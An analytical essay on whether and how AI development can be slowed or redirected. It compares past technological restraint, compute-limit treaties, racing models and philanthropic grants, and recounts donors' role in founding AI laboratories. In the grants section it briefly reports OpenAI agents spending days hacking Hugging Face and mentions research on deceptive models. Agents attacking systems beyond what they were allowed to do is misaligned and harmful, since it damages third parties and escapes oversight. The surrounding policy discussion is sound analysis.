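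AI Impacts later used a narrower definition, in which a "resisted technological temptation" is a case where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of harm to others. It has investigated three such cases: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from all three in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* He thinks challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. But nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had won approval by the usual route.

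That case is a problem for the view of Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick, irreplaceable advantage, because a faster vaccine in a pandemic seems to offer one. But most of the benefit would have gone to the public, and it is unclear how much a company such as Pfizer could have earned by releasing its vaccine earlier. Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt his cases is this uncertainty about who stood to gain. It matters for AI because a company that builds a better model can sell access to it immediately.

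### Restraint without a treaty

Grace points out that large numbers of people often behave alike without a binding agreement, so slowing AI may not require one among all countries, although many people assume it would. Many people think Victorian dress looks better than modern clothes, but hardly anyone wears it in the street because it would now seem odd. Governments with similar fears can separately pass similar laws, and a scientist may avoid a topic because colleagues would disapprove.

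Grace also lists actions that need no government. People can persuade researchers and funders to stop, pay them to stop, buy up computing power, or move money from dangerous research to safer work. A private funder could pay for most of these. Around 1940, Leo Szilárd and other physicists kept some nuclear results from Germany by asking journals to record their discoveries but delay publication. It is harder to say whether such informal pressure would hold against a technology as profitable as AI, but the record of four other technologies gives some guidance.

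### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human child exists. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States Congress debated a ban in those years but did not pass one.

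Human cloning had a close substitute, since most people who want children can have them in other ways. It also offered no quick advantage, as Barnett and colleagues point out, so the case is consistent with their theory. But it also supports Grace's argument, because people held back for a generation without a binding treaty, which is far more than most people who want to slow AI hope for. The case is weaker as a precedent because almost nobody lost anything by holding back.

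### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo in a way that later generations inherit. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials of heritable genome editing.

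One determined scientist broke the restraint within about six years, but no rush of imitators followed. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, apparently without any explicit agreement to hold back, even though it could make them more competitive. People who think technologies are inevitable can answer that the advantage would come slowly, because an edited child takes two decades to grow up. For most inherited diseases, doctors can also test embryos and implant a healthy one instead of editing. Editing embryos for greater intelligence or longer life would have no close substitute, but nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

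Private investors have begun to challenge the restraint on embryo editing. In 2025 Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, announced about $30 million for research into editing embryos safely, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was among its backers. Manhattan Genomics, another American start-up, also said it would work on embryo editing. These companies would have to get the American rule changed or treat patients abroad. Still, $30 million is a small sum for a rich investor, and it may be enough to test a restraint that depends largely on professional disapproval.

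### Nuclear power in the United States

Jeffrey Heninger tells the history of nuclear power in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). In the early 1960s, residents near San Francisco forced a utility to cancel a plant at Bodega Bay. Similar local protests grew into national organisations. These never defeated nuclear power in national politics, but federal regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes when plants were already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. For 35 years after 1978, no company began a reactor that it went on to finish. That gap ended in 2013, when work started on two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

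Heninger thinks that with better rules, nuclear electricity could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than electricity from coal. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so he estimates that moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead of coal would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year and save hardly any money.

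So the case fits the inevitability side's test, because utilities had other fuels and a new plant takes years to pay off. But those fuels were close substitutes only for the people buying electricity, and burning coal seriously harmed those who breathed the smoke. Americans gave up a large benefit for decades, and Heninger cannot tell whether anyone planned it. Regulators may have had no reason to care whether plants got built. Grace expects something similar for AI, since officials who barely understand a technology can still slow it down, even if they could never improve it.

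Restraint in building nuclear plants also led to further restraint. Korzekwa notes that until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a constant fraction. Once companies built fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply, and high costs discouraged further construction.

This restraint may now be weakening, partly because of AI. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that loosening nuclear rules to supply electricity for AI may lead officials to tolerate more exposure to radiation.

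### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and said this would happen unless negotiations succeeded, so his warning was partly a call to act and not a neutral forecast. The outcome is still impressive because, by the inevitability side's own test, nuclear weapons are the hardest technology to restrain. Barnett and colleagues use them as their main example of a technology that nobody could resist, since nothing else is nearly as destructive. Yet about 180 countries do without them. Many relied on an ally for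 protection instead, as Japan and West Germany did on the United States. Others stopped pursuing them under American pressure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, added international inspections, and making the material for a bomb requires large plants that are hard to hide.

The printing press and encryption software spread despite the authorities' efforts to control them, but nuclear weapons spread slowly even though everyone knew they worked. The difference seems to be that nuclear weapons require equipment that is harder to get. However, no country stopped the United States from building the first bomb, and by 1963 the most powerful states already had their own.

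### Which conditions hold for AI

The table gives rough judgements on the four cases and on the most advanced AI.

| | Close substitute | Quick, large advantage | Few producers | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Heritable genome editing | For most diseases | No | No | Partly |
| US nuclear power | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | For states with a strong ally | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
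| Advanced AI in 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Training only |

Cloning, genome editing and nuclear power were easy to forgo because no country or company expected them to bring a quick advantage over rivals. Nuclear weapons, the closest match for AI, did offer an immediate advantage, so restraint depended on scarce equipment and on inspectors who could check what states were doing.

Existing models and narrow systems, such as those for medical research, can partly substitute for more advanced AI. Grace thinks they could provide many of the hoped-for medical advances. Mechanize's founders would reply that no such tool competes with a machine that can do every job.

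Shocking events contributed to restraint in most of the cases. Hiroshima gave people a reason to fear the bomb, and the accident at Chernobyl in 1986 led Italians to vote against nuclear power the following year. AI has had no disaster on that scale, and such a disaster would not necessarily produce good rules. Korzekwa thinks much of the public took Chernobyl as an argument against all reactors, when it was an argument for safer ones.

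Maas finds that people abandoned technologies more easily when development was long and uncertain, with nothing to sell along the way, and when a single institution controlled the work. But several AI companies compete, and they sell each new model. Failures of restraint could also do more harm with AI. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice the waste of one, but Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Six more countries built the bomb after 1963 despite non-proliferation efforts. If Korzekwa is right, equally effective restraint on AI would provide a useful delay but eventually fail.

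### How long governments keep the option

The favourable conditions may not last. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt.

He imagines an agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. They would also move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers get around the limit. People could keep using existing models. Such a system is conceivable today because a few factories make nearly all the best chips, and most of those chips are in relatively few large data centres.

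The plan depends on models needing far more chips to train than to run. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterward. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. So even if a developer deletes every copy of a dangerous model, other countries cannot be sure that none remain. Inspectors would then have to watch every small group of chips able to run it. The plan is therefore for governments to act before anyone trains such a model.

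Better methods shrink the gap too. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, a developer could train its equal in the same time with about 400 chips after five years at the lower rate, or about 28 chips after two years at the higher rate. A limit on large data centres would not cover either. The wide range shows how uncertain it is how long such a limit would work, but even the low estimate suggests that a ban on training would hold AI back for only a few years unless it also slowed research.

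He identifies fifteen ways of losing control and classes four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The first group includes lobbying by AI companies, and the last includes progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous model. For now, he proposes comparatively modest measures: tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and developing ways to check what a data centre is computing. Private funders could pay for research on such checks before any government wants a ban.

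### Does slowing punish the most careful developers?

Grace considers an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander that companies worried about safety are more likely to listen to calls to slow down, which may let a more reckless company build advanced AI first. Grace replies that a developer's good intentions help only if it knows how to make the system safe. If no developer knows how, it matters little which one builds it first.

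She also built a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing catastrophe, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of any safety work carries over to the rival. The careful developer does best by working entirely on safety, even though its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero, because its work makes the rival's AI safer. This result depends on the rival using the safety work, which a reckless company might not do.

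The objection is strongest against voluntary restraint. Appeals to conscience and refusals to invest mainly affect companies that care what the people behind them think. A law that covers every developer in a country avoids this problem, but it does not bind developers abroad.

### Rivals abroad

Many people think the United States cannot slow down because China would overtake it. Grace tests this with a game in which two countries each have wealth worth 10 and can build advanced AI at a cost of 1. A country that builds alone takes the other's wealth. But if either country builds, there is a 50% chance that AI destroys everything both countries have. The table shows one country's average result.

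| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Does not build | 0 | −10 |
| Builds | −1 | −6 |

The best choice here is to copy the rival. If the rival builds, a country loses 6 by building and 10 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the country loses 1 by building and nothing by holding back too. The best choice also depends on the chance of destruction. With Grace's numbers, a country should build whatever its rival does if that chance is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%.

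She treats extinction as no worse than conquest, which is hard to accept. If extinction is ten times as bad as conquest, a country should hold back whenever its rival does, provided the chance of destruction is above about 8%. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%, so experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should still expect a race.

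Between the two thresholds, each country's choice depends on what it believes the other will do, and such beliefs are often wrong. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* describes how American experts in the 1950s raced to match a supposed Soviet stockpile of long-range missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had about forty. Later, the Soviet government continued a vast biological weapons programme because it thought the American decision to give up such weapons was a trick.

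Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends that donors fund unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. In these talks, scientists and retired officials can exchange information about AI, work on technical problems, and report back to their governments. Founders Pledge acknowledges that participants might lie or spy, and that news of a rival's progress could speed up the race. It judges these risks acceptable because a government that knows little tends to prepare for the worst. It has made small grants itself, giving $100,000 for a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and €115,000 for talks on AI and biological weapons. It also recommends FAR.AI, which supports meetings between leading Western and Chinese AI scientists.

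It cites as a precedent the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides met during the Cold War, and credits them with leading to arms control treaties. Governments had their own reasons to sign those treaties, so the scientists' share of the credit is uncertain. But the cost is low enough that even a small chance of helping could justify it.

Peter Barnett partly accepts the objection about rivals. He thinks a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, and that lasting restraint must be global and open to inspection. Grace asks for less because she is defending any useful delay, which similar laws in a few countries might achieve. Barnett wants to prevent anyone from building a catastrophic system, and a single country outside the agreement could defeat that aim. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections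 of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

### The jump after a pause

If companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods during a pause, developers can use all those chips and methods as soon as the pause ends. Suppose the available computing power doubles every year and methods become three times as efficient each year. After a two-year ban on large training runs, a developer could train with 36 times the effective computing power it had before. It would be about where it would have been without the ban, but without the intermediate models that might have warned people of trouble.

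But the size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If companies also stopped adding chips for those two years, the jump would be ninefold, and developers would remain about nine months behind their original schedule once growth resumed. If research stopped too, they would remain the full two years behind. Companies that cannot train better models would also have less reason to buy chips, and the history of nuclear power suggests that people who build less also learn less. Peter Barnett's plan covers both chips and research for this reason, which would require much more intrusive monitoring, including regular interviews with researchers about their work.

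Another version of the objection is that, if the world can manage only a short pause, it may do more good just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have more advanced systems to study. Grace considers this plausible and does not try to settle it. But pausing late requires somebody to recognise the right moment, and Peter Barnett argues that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a system is close to being too dangerous.

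## The case that funders can change AI's direction but not its arrival

People who doubt that anyone can hold back advanced AI for long may still think that private money can improve what happens when it arrives. Donors might influence which kind of AI arrives first, or pay researchers to find ways of controlling it in time. People who take this middle position accept much of what Mechanize's founders believe about where technology is heading, but reject their claim that humanity will develop the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses.

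### Order instead of speed

The middle position rests on differential technology development, an idea Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002). He conceded that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought they could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

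Bostrom limited his pessimism about bans to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. The most advanced AI needs chips from some of the most complex factories in the world, so a funder can accept his reasoning and still try to delay it.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) look for cases where one technology reduces the risk of another, and ask whether anyone can change which arrives first. They name philanthropic research funders among those who could use this approach, and consider it especially promising for AI and synthetic biology.

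Changing the order in which technologies arrive has a different effect from slowing all of them. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in eight years and the protection against it in ten, leaving people unprotected for two years. If a government halves the speed of all research, the two technologies arrive after 16 and 20 years, and the unprotected period doubles to four years. If a funder instead speeds up the protection by two years, the unprotected period disappears, even though the dangerous technology arrives on its original date. Delaying only the dangerous technology by two years would work equally well. According to *Differential progress*, an entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, Bostrom originally offered his proposal as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

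A delay is also worth more when protective research is going well. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical model of how fast to scale up a risky technology, allows for harms that become harder to reduce as the technology spreads. In that case, going slowly gives researchers more time and also keeps the problem small enough to solve. But if research achieves little, going slowly can backfire. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a simulation of rules for pacing AI, a ceiling on risk raises the overall chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points when safety research is only a quarter as productive as the central estimate. This is because a lower risk can add up to more if it lasts longer. A risk of 1% a month for one year comes to about 11%, while 0.5% a month for three years comes to about 17%. The result depends on how the modellers represent the danger, so the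 20 points are not a forecast, but it suggests that anyone paying for delay should care about what researchers do with the time.

*Differential Technology Development* sorts protective technologies by how they work. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, like the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies leave it unchanged and limit the damage. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do for coal. In AI, examples would be, respectively, training methods that make a model honest, software that finds security holes before an AI attacker does, and tools that assist workers instead of replacing them.

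Anders Sandberg also argues that private funders suit this work because a protective project needs only one backer who sees its value, whereas an attempt to stop a dangerous technology fails if a single developer mistakenly goes ahead. If ten funders each independently have a 20% chance of supporting a good project, the chance that at least one does is about 89%.

### How an early lead can decide the outcome

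Some technologies improve as more people adopt them, because manufacturers learn from experience and users report faults. W. Brian Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that chance events can then decide which of two technologies takes the whole market, even if it is the worse one, an outcome economists call lock-in.

Suppose buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. At the start, half of them value A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half value A at 6 and B at 10. Each purchase makes the chosen technology worth 1 more to every later buyer.

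At first all buyers follow their own tastes, so the order in which they happen to arrive decides which technology gets ahead. Once B leads by five purchases, every later buyer chooses B, even those who prefer A, because B's lead is worth 5 to them and their taste for A is worth only 4.

A and B begin with equal chances. If a funder pays for two extra purchases of A at the start, A's chance of winning rises to 70%. If the funder waits until B has just taken its five-purchase lead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 per buyer still wins back the buyers who naturally prefer A. After another hundred sales of B, the subsidy has to exceed 101. Arthur warns that small subsidies for the losing technology achieve nothing after lock-in, while large ones can drive the former winner out of the market.

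He suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and their production runs extended its lead. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. Steam might still have lost with equal investment, since drivers care about more than weight and fuel. Lock-in is hard to establish in any real case because nobody can observe how good the losing technology would have become.

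Arthur also assumed that nobody owns or promotes either technology. AI companies promote theirs, so a donor who pays to give a competing technology an early lead should expect them to spend money to overcome it.

### When a temporary subsidy is enough

Arthur's buyers choose among technologies, while *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous, 2012) models how researchers choose which technologies to improve, using clean and dirty energy. Researchers work on whichever offers more profit. If dirty technology is already better and sells more, they improve it further, and the gap widens. A subsidy can move them to clean technology, and once that has improved enough, it is profitable enough to keep them there without a subsidy.

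Whether a temporary subsidy prevents disaster depends on how easily buyers can replace the dirty product with the clean one. If the two are close substitutes, buyers switch to the clean one as it improves. If they are weak substitutes, a growing economy keeps using more of both, so pollution continues to rise and governments have to intervene permanently.

In this model, the longer a subsidy is delayed, the longer it must last. Suppose researchers improve whatever they work on by 5% a year, and dirty technology is currently twice as good as clean. A subsidy that moves all the researchers to clean technology must last about 14 years for it to catch up. If the subsidy starts ten years later, it must last about 24 years. Acemoglu and his co-authors also find that the best policy combines research subsidies with a tax on pollution. Private funders can provide only the subsidies, because they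 have no power to tax.

Solar power is the usual example of successfully redirecting a technology. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar panel falls by about 20% each time total shipments double, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. Drago credits early investment and subsidies with sustaining renewable energy until it could compete. But governments provided much of that support over several decades, so solar power is better evidence that money can redirect a technology than that philanthropists can.

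The comparison with AI also has a limit. Most of the pollution is gone once coal supplies only a tenth of electricity, but a single unsafe system might be enough to cause a catastrophe even if nine-tenths of advanced AI systems are safe.

### Whether AI can still be redirected

The two models suggest that a private funder has a good chance of redirecting a technology when the field is young, rivals spend little, the version it favours can eventually pay for itself, and nobody has settled the standards. Advanced AI as a whole meets few of these conditions, but some parts of AI safety meet most.

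The methods for building large models are well established, and thousands of engineers have spent years improving them. Research on checking and controlling such models is much younger. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is almost as large as its total 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building. In a field that small, one donor can still affect what many researchers work on.

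The AI companies' spending is the biggest obstacle, because philanthropists have so much less money. A protective research programme does not have to match that spending, but it has to hire from the same pool. Drago mentions a reported offer from Meta of about $1.5 billion to a single AI researcher, which is close to what all the philanthropists in the field expect to give in a year.

Some protections can pay for themselves. Companies that use AI want models that follow instructions and resist hackers, so developers can sell those qualities. It is much less clear who would buy a proof that some future model will not deceive its makers. Donors may have to fund that work until a law or a frightening incident creates demand for it. But the sooner a protection becomes profitable, the more likely a company would have developed it without a donation.

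AI standards are partly settled. Developers have committed to particular chips, software and training methods, and a donor could hardly persuade them to start again. But governments and companies are still working out how to test a dangerous model, who should inspect it and what would count as proof of safety. Sandberg notes that the first technology to arrive can shape the rules for later ones. A testing method that regulators adopt early might therefore last, whether it is good or bad.

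### What funders are buying

Coefficient Giving's largest grants fit this strategy fairly well. In July 2026 it announced $160 million for Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) compares the grant with Elon Musk's support for OpenAI when it launched as a non-profit, which was about a quarter as large. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on the organisation's hiring and need for computing power. Resolution will use AI systems to help with the mathematical theory of alignment, alongside experiments, but will not run large training projects. It hopes to become more confident that a system is safe, or to find out why alignment is hard. The second result could strengthen the case for a halt, so a grant meant to redirect AI might help those who want to stop it.

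Redwood Research will use a grant of more than $70 million to expand its work, including research on ways to limit the damage a deceptive model could do. Developers could add such safeguards to models they already have, so the safeguards are useful even if nobody changes how AI is built. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

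Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, received a $68 million grant, more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. It is roughly tripling its capacity. A late pause depends on someone noticing that AI is about to become dangerous. Better measurement would make that more likely, though it protects nobody directly.

Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant within 12 days of the first conversation. It argues that money now is worth more than the same amount in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. That is sensible if advanced AI may come within a few years, but approving grants so quickly leaves less time to find out whether a project is any good.

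Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants AI to slow down but is paying to change who benefits from it. On 13 September 2026 he wrote on LinkedIn that slower growth would leave more time to make sure the benefits outweigh the harm, according to the L.A. Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access*. The next day his foundation pledged $1 billion over two years. Education and health care will each get 40% of the money, and agriculture and digital projects such as language data will each get 10%.

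The foundation has chosen a problem where donations can achieve a lot. It reports that speech recognition fails less than 6% of the time in English, and that the failure rate is over ten times higher in Yoruba, a major West African language. Companies have had less reason to solve this because many of the people affected are poor. The money could change what AI can do for billions of people, but none of it is for slowing AI or keeping control of more advanced systems. It might even slightly increase demand for AI by making it useful to more people.

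### Knowing which technologies protect

Funders who want to speed up protective technologies have to know which ones are protective, and Nielsen (2024) argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that this is often unclear. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to attack first. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or they might let companies and governments influence what people think. Nielsen found that well-informed people often think it is obvious whether a technology is protective and give opposite answers.

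In his 2002 list, Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early because it could help reduce other risks, such as those from tiny self-copying machines. He thought people would have to face superintelligence's own dangers at some point anyway. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether such judgements just reflect whatever danger people are discussing at the time.

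This is a serious problem for private funders, because a grant to the wrong technology can do harm as well as waste money. Some safety research has already made AI products more useful. Sandberg thinks people can judge a protective technology more reliably if it acts directly on the danger than if it has many uses. By that test, a better lock on a data centre is a safe choice, but a more capable AI system for alignment research is a risky one. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different views regularly reassess each line of work.

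He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He writes that the locks on his house are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. Partially restricting dangerous work is compatible with funding protective work, and Bostrom's definition includes both.

### Does the more useful version win anyway?

Mechanize's founders would answer that donors cannot choose which kind of AI prevails, because autonomous systems will be more useful than tools that assist workers. Drago replies that many people will pay for tools that keep them employed, and that talented researchers can decide to build those tools first. He thinks timing matters because the market for such tools is strongest while most people still have jobs and wages to spend.

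Arthur's reasoning implies that the cost of overcoming a technology's initial advantage rises faster than the advantage itself. Suppose every buyer initially values an autonomous system at 10 and an assistive tool at 6, and each purchase of the tool adds 1 to its value. To make the tool catch up before anyone buys the autonomous system, a funder must pay the first four buyers 4, 3, 2 and 1, or 10 in total. If the autonomous system starts at 20 instead, the payments begin at 14 and add up to 105, so an advantage three and a half times as large costs more than ten times as much to overcome.

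This also assumes that the tool keeps improving. If the need for a human worker limits how useful it can become, as Mechanize's founders believe, the funder would have to pay for as long as people kept buying. So much money is already going into autonomous systems that philanthropists are unlikely to keep them off the market for long by funding assistive tools.

But most of the protections that funders buy do not have to compete with AI. Quantum computers, for example, may one day break nearly all current encryption, but people can deal with this danger without making the computers less useful. Sandberg describes how Google, the US National Security Agency and others are racing to put new encryption in place before the machines become powerful enough. Similarly, a way of detecting deception in an AI model could be ready before the most dangerous models arrive, even if companies build those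 models on schedule.

The order in which two technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if both eventually arrive. Sandberg points out that nothing required people to invent vaccines after they began crossing oceans. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Smallpox vaccination did eventually reach both continents, but only after centuries of deaths.

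Protections that donors pay for help only if developers use them. Coded locks on American nuclear weapons became mandatory in the 1960s, but Sandberg reports that resentment in the armed forces delayed their introduction for many years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to zeros. This happened even though the locks had the authority of the US government behind them, which a foundation lacks. A foundation can pay for an AI safety method, publish it and offer it free, but a company has a reason to leave it out if it makes a model slower or more expensive to run.

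## The case that private funders speed AI up or should not set its pace

Companies can ignore safety methods they did not pay for, so some funders have sought a say inside the companies by buying shares in young AI laboratories or making gifts large enough to come with a board seat. Critics answer that this money helped create the companies now racing to build advanced AI, and so brought it closer. Others object to any attempt by rich people to speed up or slow down AI, because nobody elected them.

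### DeepMind's early investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, now a leading AI developer, in London in 2010. They wanted to build machines with general intelligence, an aim that few investors then took seriously. Hassabis and Legg met one who did, the billionaire Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which then had a different name. The institute, which now campaigns for an international halt, therefore helped DeepMind find its first big investor.

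Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, also bought shares in DeepMind. Both worried about advanced AI, and Musk later said he had invested to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make money. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The founders negotiated an ethics board as part of the sale, but the early investors no longer had shares to vote with.

### OpenAI's donors

Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, partly as a counterweight to Google. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received only about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Musk gave $38 million of it.

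OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, so the $137 million would have paid for roughly thirty such runs. Non-profit status also helped OpenAI hire. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid them, and nine accepted.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. If OpenAI received the whole grant within its first four years, Musk and Open Philanthropy together supplied about half of its donations.

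Donations soon fell short of computing costs. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take money from investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

### Anthropic's first round

Several senior OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Manifund now lists the center, since renamed Macroscopic, among the largest safety funders. Moskovitz invested "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money," his wife, Cari Tuna, told Forbes India. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, another large donor to AI safety, put about $500 million into Anthropic through his cryptocurrency businesses, which collapsed that November.

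People worried about AI founded or financed one laboratory after another, often because they distrusted the existing ones. How much this sped up AI depends on how many capable teams already existed. In the earlier example of competing teams, adding a second team shortens the wait far more than adding a tenth team does. DeepMind and OpenAI started when there were few such teams, so their founding may have sped up AI considerably. However, the example overstates the effect because it treats each new team as extra effort, when most of the researchers who joined OpenAI would otherwise have worked on AI elsewhere.

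Tallinn told the news outlet Semafor in 2023 that he had hoped to steer AI companies towards safety by investing in them, but feared the approach had failed. He was glad that Anthropic cared about safety but thought that creating another developer was also a form of proliferation.

### Learning from human feedback

Critics also blame safety research for making chatbots good enough to sell. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down precisely. In one experiment, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the researchers trained the robot to earn high scores from that model.

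Christiano meant the method to make AI pursue what people intend, but it also solved a commercial problem. A model like GPT-3 has learned to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions. OpenAI asked people to rank the model's answers and trained it to produce the kind they preferred. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method, and this started the current AI race.

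Christiano has since defended the work, arguing that it sped AI up only a little because developers would soon have found this method or a similar one. That is plausible, since any company selling a language model wants it to follow instructions. In OpenAI's tests, training only on examples of good answers also produced part of the improvement. The research probably brought useful chatbots forward by months rather than years, although nobody can measure this. It also gave safety researchers a tool they still use.

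Charitable foundations may also speed up AI by increasing demand for it. Many encourage the organisations they support to adopt commercial AI tools. Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this pressure was dangerous and that foundations should pay for safety testing instead.

### Would the laboratories have found other money?

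The funders' main defence is that somebody else would have paid, and recent experience supports this. The administrators of Bankman-Fried's bankrupt companies sold their Anthropic shares to other investors in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. Around the same time, a prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, if it gave up its charitable status. The sum was more than 30 times EleutherAI's annual budget, but it refused.

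The defence is weaker for the early years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a decade earlier, AI bored most venture capitalists, who had seen the field disappoint investors before. Tuna's remark about Anthropic implies that ordinary investors still had doubts in 2021. A venture capitalist could have matched the donations OpenAI received, but could not have offered the non-profit status that persuaded nine researchers to accept lower pay.

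A funder who says that investing in a laboratory did no harm because other money was available cannot also claim that boycotting that laboratory would have done much good. Suppose other backers would have replaced 90% of Open Philanthropy's $30 million if it had refused to give. The grant then added only $3 million to OpenAI's budget, so giving it did little to speed up AI, and refusing would have done equally little to slow AI down.

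A funder can answer this without contradiction in two ways. First, investors replace money that earns a profit more readily than money that doesn't, so a funder's research grants may matter even if their shares in an AI company do not. Second, who invests matters as well as how much. If Tallinn had stayed out of Anthropic, someone who cared less about safety might have bought his shares. A funder who makes this second argument has to show that owning the shares gave them some influence.

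### The board that dismissed Altman

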